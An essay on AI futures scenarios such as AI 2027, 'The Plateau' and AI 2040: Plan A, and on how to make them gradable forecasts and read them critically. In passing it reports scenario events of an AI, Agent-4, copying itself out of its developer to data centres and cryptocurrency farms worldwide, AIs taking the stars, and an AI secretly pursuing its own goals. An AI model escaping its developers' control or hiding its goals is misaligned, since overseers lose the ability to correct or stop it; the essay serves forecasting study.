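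Besides the two main changes to *AI 2027*, Veld also made three smaller ones: it is somewhat easier to give an AI the intended goals, the American government responds more competently, and AI is better at persuading people. So if the story turns out better or worse for humans than *AI 2027*, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra competitors.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog says that in the scenario's ending, humanity keeps Earth while the AIs take the stars. Another thought the plot relied too much on the theft of weights. That criticism may be right about the path the plot takes, but the story doesn't depend on one theft. Agent-4 keeps in reserve the option of copying itself out of OpenBrain without Chinese help, and later copies itself to data centres and cryptocurrency farms around the world.

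### Writing better scenarios

In July 2025, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control the best systems. Each lists its assumptions at the start. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study, *The future of AI*, the scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

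In "The Plateau", one of the five scenarios, shortages of good training data and investment have slowed AI progress by late 2026. The scenario was wrong about progress, since in November 2026 the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every few months. One wrong scenario doesn't make the whole set a failure, but without probabilities, a set this wide gives readers little help in deciding what to prepare for.

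The five scenarios are also not fully independent of *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations contacted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, for informal feedback, and Veld's acknowledgements appear to include Juijn. Sharing ideas can improve a draft, but it makes any agreement between these scenarios weaker evidence.

The two endings of "The Plateau" depend on the result of a single training run, a feature other authors could copy. The leading company begins the run in early 2027, using five times as much computing power as any public model. If the result is disappointing, investment collapses and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If the run succeeds, powerful AI spreads widely and cyberattacks follow. Readers can watch for the result and change their plans without waiting until 2029 to see which ending was closer.

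Authors can also turn parts of a story into forecasts. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and almost half of China's AI computing power ends up working for one group. A forecaster could restate this, with invented probabilities, as follows:

- **Claim:** one organisation controls at least half of the computing power used for AI in China.
- **Probability:** 15% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2030.
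- **Baseline:** the companies stay separate.
- **Early sign:** the government orders them to share algorithms, as it does in the story.
- **Judge:** a named analyst outside the project, who reports at the end of 2027 and again at the end of 2030.

The remaining 70% covers both a later merger and no merger at all, so the forecast allows for a merger never happening, which a single date would not. Unlike the story, the forecast can also be given a Brier score.

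Some claims are too vague to treat this way. "The AI secretly pursues its own goals" might remain hard to define even after it happened. Muehlhauser mentions that one could write down a vague forecast and appoint someone to judge it later, but warns that this can be prohibitively expensive. It may still be worth the money for the few claims that a takeover story depends on.

Baselines are easiest to collect when the forecast is new, since it is too late to poll the experts of 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to predict that year's test scores, company revenue, public opinion and effect of AI on the speed of research. Comparing their answers with the professional forecasts could later show whether the professionals did better than interested amateurs.

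The project has also published updates or gradings in most quarters since late 2025. That is a far better record than that of the older exercises, whose authors rarely checked their scenarios against events. But its update for the second quarter of 2026 didn't come out until mid-August, partly because the staff were busy finishing *AI 2040*. A funder could avoid such delays by paying outsiders in advance to grade a scenario on fixed dates, whether or not its authors had time or liked the result.

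### Reading them

Readers can guard against some of the effects of a vivid story by writing down a probability for the outcome before reading and again afterwards. If the second probability is much higher and the reader can't name an argument or fact that justifies the change, the increase may come only from having imagined the outcome in detail, as seems to have happened to Tetlock's experts when they worked through scenarios about Canada.

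Reading a second, conflicting scenario before making a costly decision also helps. The transport experts became less willing to commit money to fixed projects after considering all the scenarios. Someone who has read *AI 2027* could read "The Plateau" next, then look for measures worth having in both scenarios. Better security at AI companies is a plausible example, because theft and cyberattacks cause trouble in both.

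### What *AI 2040: Plan A* does differently

In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents mainly as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They delay it until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The authors do not expect governments to adopt this plan, but they do present its consequences as predictions.

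They also compare the plan with four alternatives, which cover the main ways they think the United States could respond or fail to respond. Their supplements discuss the plan's assumptions and the possibility that the deal breaks down. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can therefore see which parts of the plan depend on it, which is harder with a single continuous story.

The purpose is scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. Its proponents think most AI policy proposals fail this test. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that proposals fail when people work through how they would carry them out and what the consequences would be. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) called for a large set of competing scenarios, some predicting events and others setting out plans, because nobody had publicly worked through the rival proposals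 in as much depth.

This use of scenarios fits the older evidence well. Eisenhower's teams and the players of the Berlin game learned most by following a policy to its consequences, without needing to predict what would happen. If a plan fails even in a scenario written by its supporters, it probably has a serious weakness. Success in such a scenario is much weaker evidence that the plan would work, since the supporters also decide how everyone else responds.

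*AI 2040* seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. The reader who noticed that the government never takes over the AI companies also doubted that politicians would think this way, and wanted the authors at least to list their political assumptions more explicitly.

Predictions that depend on a plan are also hard to grade, because the plan may not be carried out. If the United States and China make no agreement in 2029, nobody will find out whether public research would have let dozens of companies catch up. The steps before the agreement are easier to check. By November 2028, for example, it will be clear whether reporters and voters kept asking both presidential candidates what they would do about AI, and whether the candidates suggested increasingly dramatic measures, as they do in the story.
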